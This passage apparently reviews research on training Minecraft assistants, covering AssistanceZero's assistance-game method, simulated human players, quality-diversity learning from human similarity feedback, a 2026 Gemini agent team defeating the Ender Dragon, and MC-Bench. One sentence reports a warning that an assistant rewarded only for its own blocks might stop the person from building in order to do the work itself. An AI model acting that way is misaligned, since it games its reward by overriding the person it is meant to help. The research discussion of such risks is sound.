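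In their version of Minecraft, the world is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and θ is the blueprint of a house. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it brings the building further from it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and the search uses both predictions. If the network gives an 80 per cent chance that planks belong in a spot, placing them there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chance is 40 per cent, it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's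 actions make the plan clearer.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, and training it further to place correct ones, helped it build 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent in the same test. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

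An assistant needs far more practice than real people can provide, so the researchers built a simulated person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. A model that only copied these people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, completing 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for people. Models trained only to build efficiently were much too fast. The best simulated person combined imitation with planning and completed 91 per cent.

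The table compares AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation, all working with this simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

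Imitation barely helped, even though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. But they had recordings of the expert assistant from only nine sessions, and many more recordings might have produced a better imitator.

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in random order alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The participants saw the blueprint as a transparent overlay, which was hidden from the assistants. Their average ratings for helpfulness, on a five-point scale, were 1.7 for the imitation assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it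 had built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The study did not include an assistant trained on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that preference learning for chatbots compares single replies, and that the equivalent here would be comparing single actions, such as moving left and moving up. That is a fair objection to comparing single actions, but annotators could have compared longer clips of the assistant, as they did for Atari games. The results are good evidence that an assistance game can beat imitation from a small dataset, but they do not show that it beats preference learning.

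The method also needs a reward that a program can calculate, which the waterfall task lacks. During training, a program had the complete blueprint and could check every block against it. To train a waterfall assistant the same way, researchers would need many examples of what people find beautiful, in a form that a program could use to calculate the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues face a similar problem in their plan for chatbots, and propose that a language model judge whether the task is complete. An assistance game can help an agent discover which goal a person has, but someone still has to provide a way to measure success for each possible goal.

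### Learning what people find different

A person who wants a beautiful waterfall may have no specific design in mind and may prefer to see several kinds before choosing. Quality-diversity algorithms search for a varied collection of good results. They divide the possible results into cells, such as by a waterfall's height and width, and keep the best result found in each cell. They aim to maximise the sum of these results' scores, so a good low waterfall can stay in the collection even if a tall one scores higher.

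Someone normally has to choose the measurements that define the cells. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn them from people instead. An annotator sees three results and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A network turns each result into a short list of numbers, and training places similar results close together. If the annotator says the second is more similar, the loss is

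loss = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3)),

where D is the distance between two results and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero once the third result is at least 1 further from the first than the second is.

The earliest results are often poor, and differences between them may not matter later. The method therefore gathers new human feedback as the collection improves, updates the network and sorts the collection again. Preference learning needs fresh clips for the same reason.

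On a robot arm and a maze, the learned measurements worked about as well as hand-designed ones and better than those a program found without feedback. In image generation, the method produced more varied pictures, and people preferred its results. Ding and colleagues did not test the method in a world like Minecraft and leave open-ended environments to future work. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) used a similar method, which also made results more varied by human standards on a set of benchmark control tasks.

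OMNI, another method from 2023, uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. The agent practises the interesting tasks on which it is making progress. This directs exploration without asking people for feedback, but it relies on the language model's predictions of what is interesting.

Similarity questions do not show which results are good, so the algorithm still needs a score to choose the best waterfall in each cell. For beauty, that score would have to come from human preferences or a model judge. The method could then keep the best waterfall of each kind, including those with and without a cave behind them. An agent trained with a single reward model of people's average preference will tend to build the cave every time if most people like it, even if some do not.

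### Telling a general agent what to do

Language-model agents can now play Minecraft from an instruction in words, without any training for the task. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

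Each agent wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character, and read the text that came back, instead of looking at a screen and pressing keys. A program might send the character to a location to mine all the iron nearby, then report its position, health and inventory. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22 per cent of which ended in an error. They divided up the work through the game's chat and stored useful code and coordinates in a shared memory. Nobody gave them a strategy or intervened during the run.

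The agents died 605 times, and the final fight shows how clear feedback helped them recover from failure. Their programs could read the dragon's health throughout, so they could tell whether a plan was working. For hours, the dragon kept returning to full health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent realised that crystals on top of ten tall pillars were healing it. The agents climbed stacks of dirt beside the pillars and destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one broke. The server's log confirmed the win.

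Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon in 2026, but one gave its agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools and the other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. The Gemini agents had only the standard library and its route planner. These tools still gave them information that human players lack, including the position of blocks behind solid rock. The agents also played on Easy difficulty. The result comes from a single run, so how often the same setup would succeed is unknown.

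The instructions described defeating the dragon as "the only criterion" and allowed any means within the rules of survival mode. No health bar or server log entry shows whether a waterfall looks good, so an agent could finish one without any sign that people would find it ugly. The Gemini agents also received text instead of pictures, so an agent in their position would have to judge how the waterfall looks from a list of block positions, unless researchers also gave it screenshots. It may know a great deal from its training data about what players admire, and could plausibly build a decent waterfall, but the dragon run does not test this.

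Other recent tests of general agents in Minecraft also measure progress towards fixed goals. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) counts 24 milestones on the way to killing the dragon, such as crafting a furnace and picking up a blaze rod. *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) describes a 141-hour test in which OpenAI's model got further than any other AI system.

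Taste matters more in MC-Bench, a website launched in 2025. Language models write code that builds a structure in Minecraft from a short description, and visitors vote for the better of two results before they learn which models made them. This resembles the BASALT evaluation, except that the models place blocks directly and do not have to gather materials or find a suitable site. The votes are used to compare models, but they could also serve as preference labels for training one.

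A person can also correct a general agent in words, for example by asking for a taller waterfall with fewer straight edges. This takes one sentence, whereas a reward model might need hundreds of comparisons to learn the same thing. However, verbal correction works only if the person can say what is wrong. Many people can tell which of two waterfalls they prefer but can't explain why, and a reward model can combine such choices from a large group.

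Judging could easily cost more than building. At list prices, the four Gemini agents cost about $520 in total until they won, or roughly $4.80 per agent-hour of play. The BASALT organisers paid about that hourly amount for a single human comparison in 2022.
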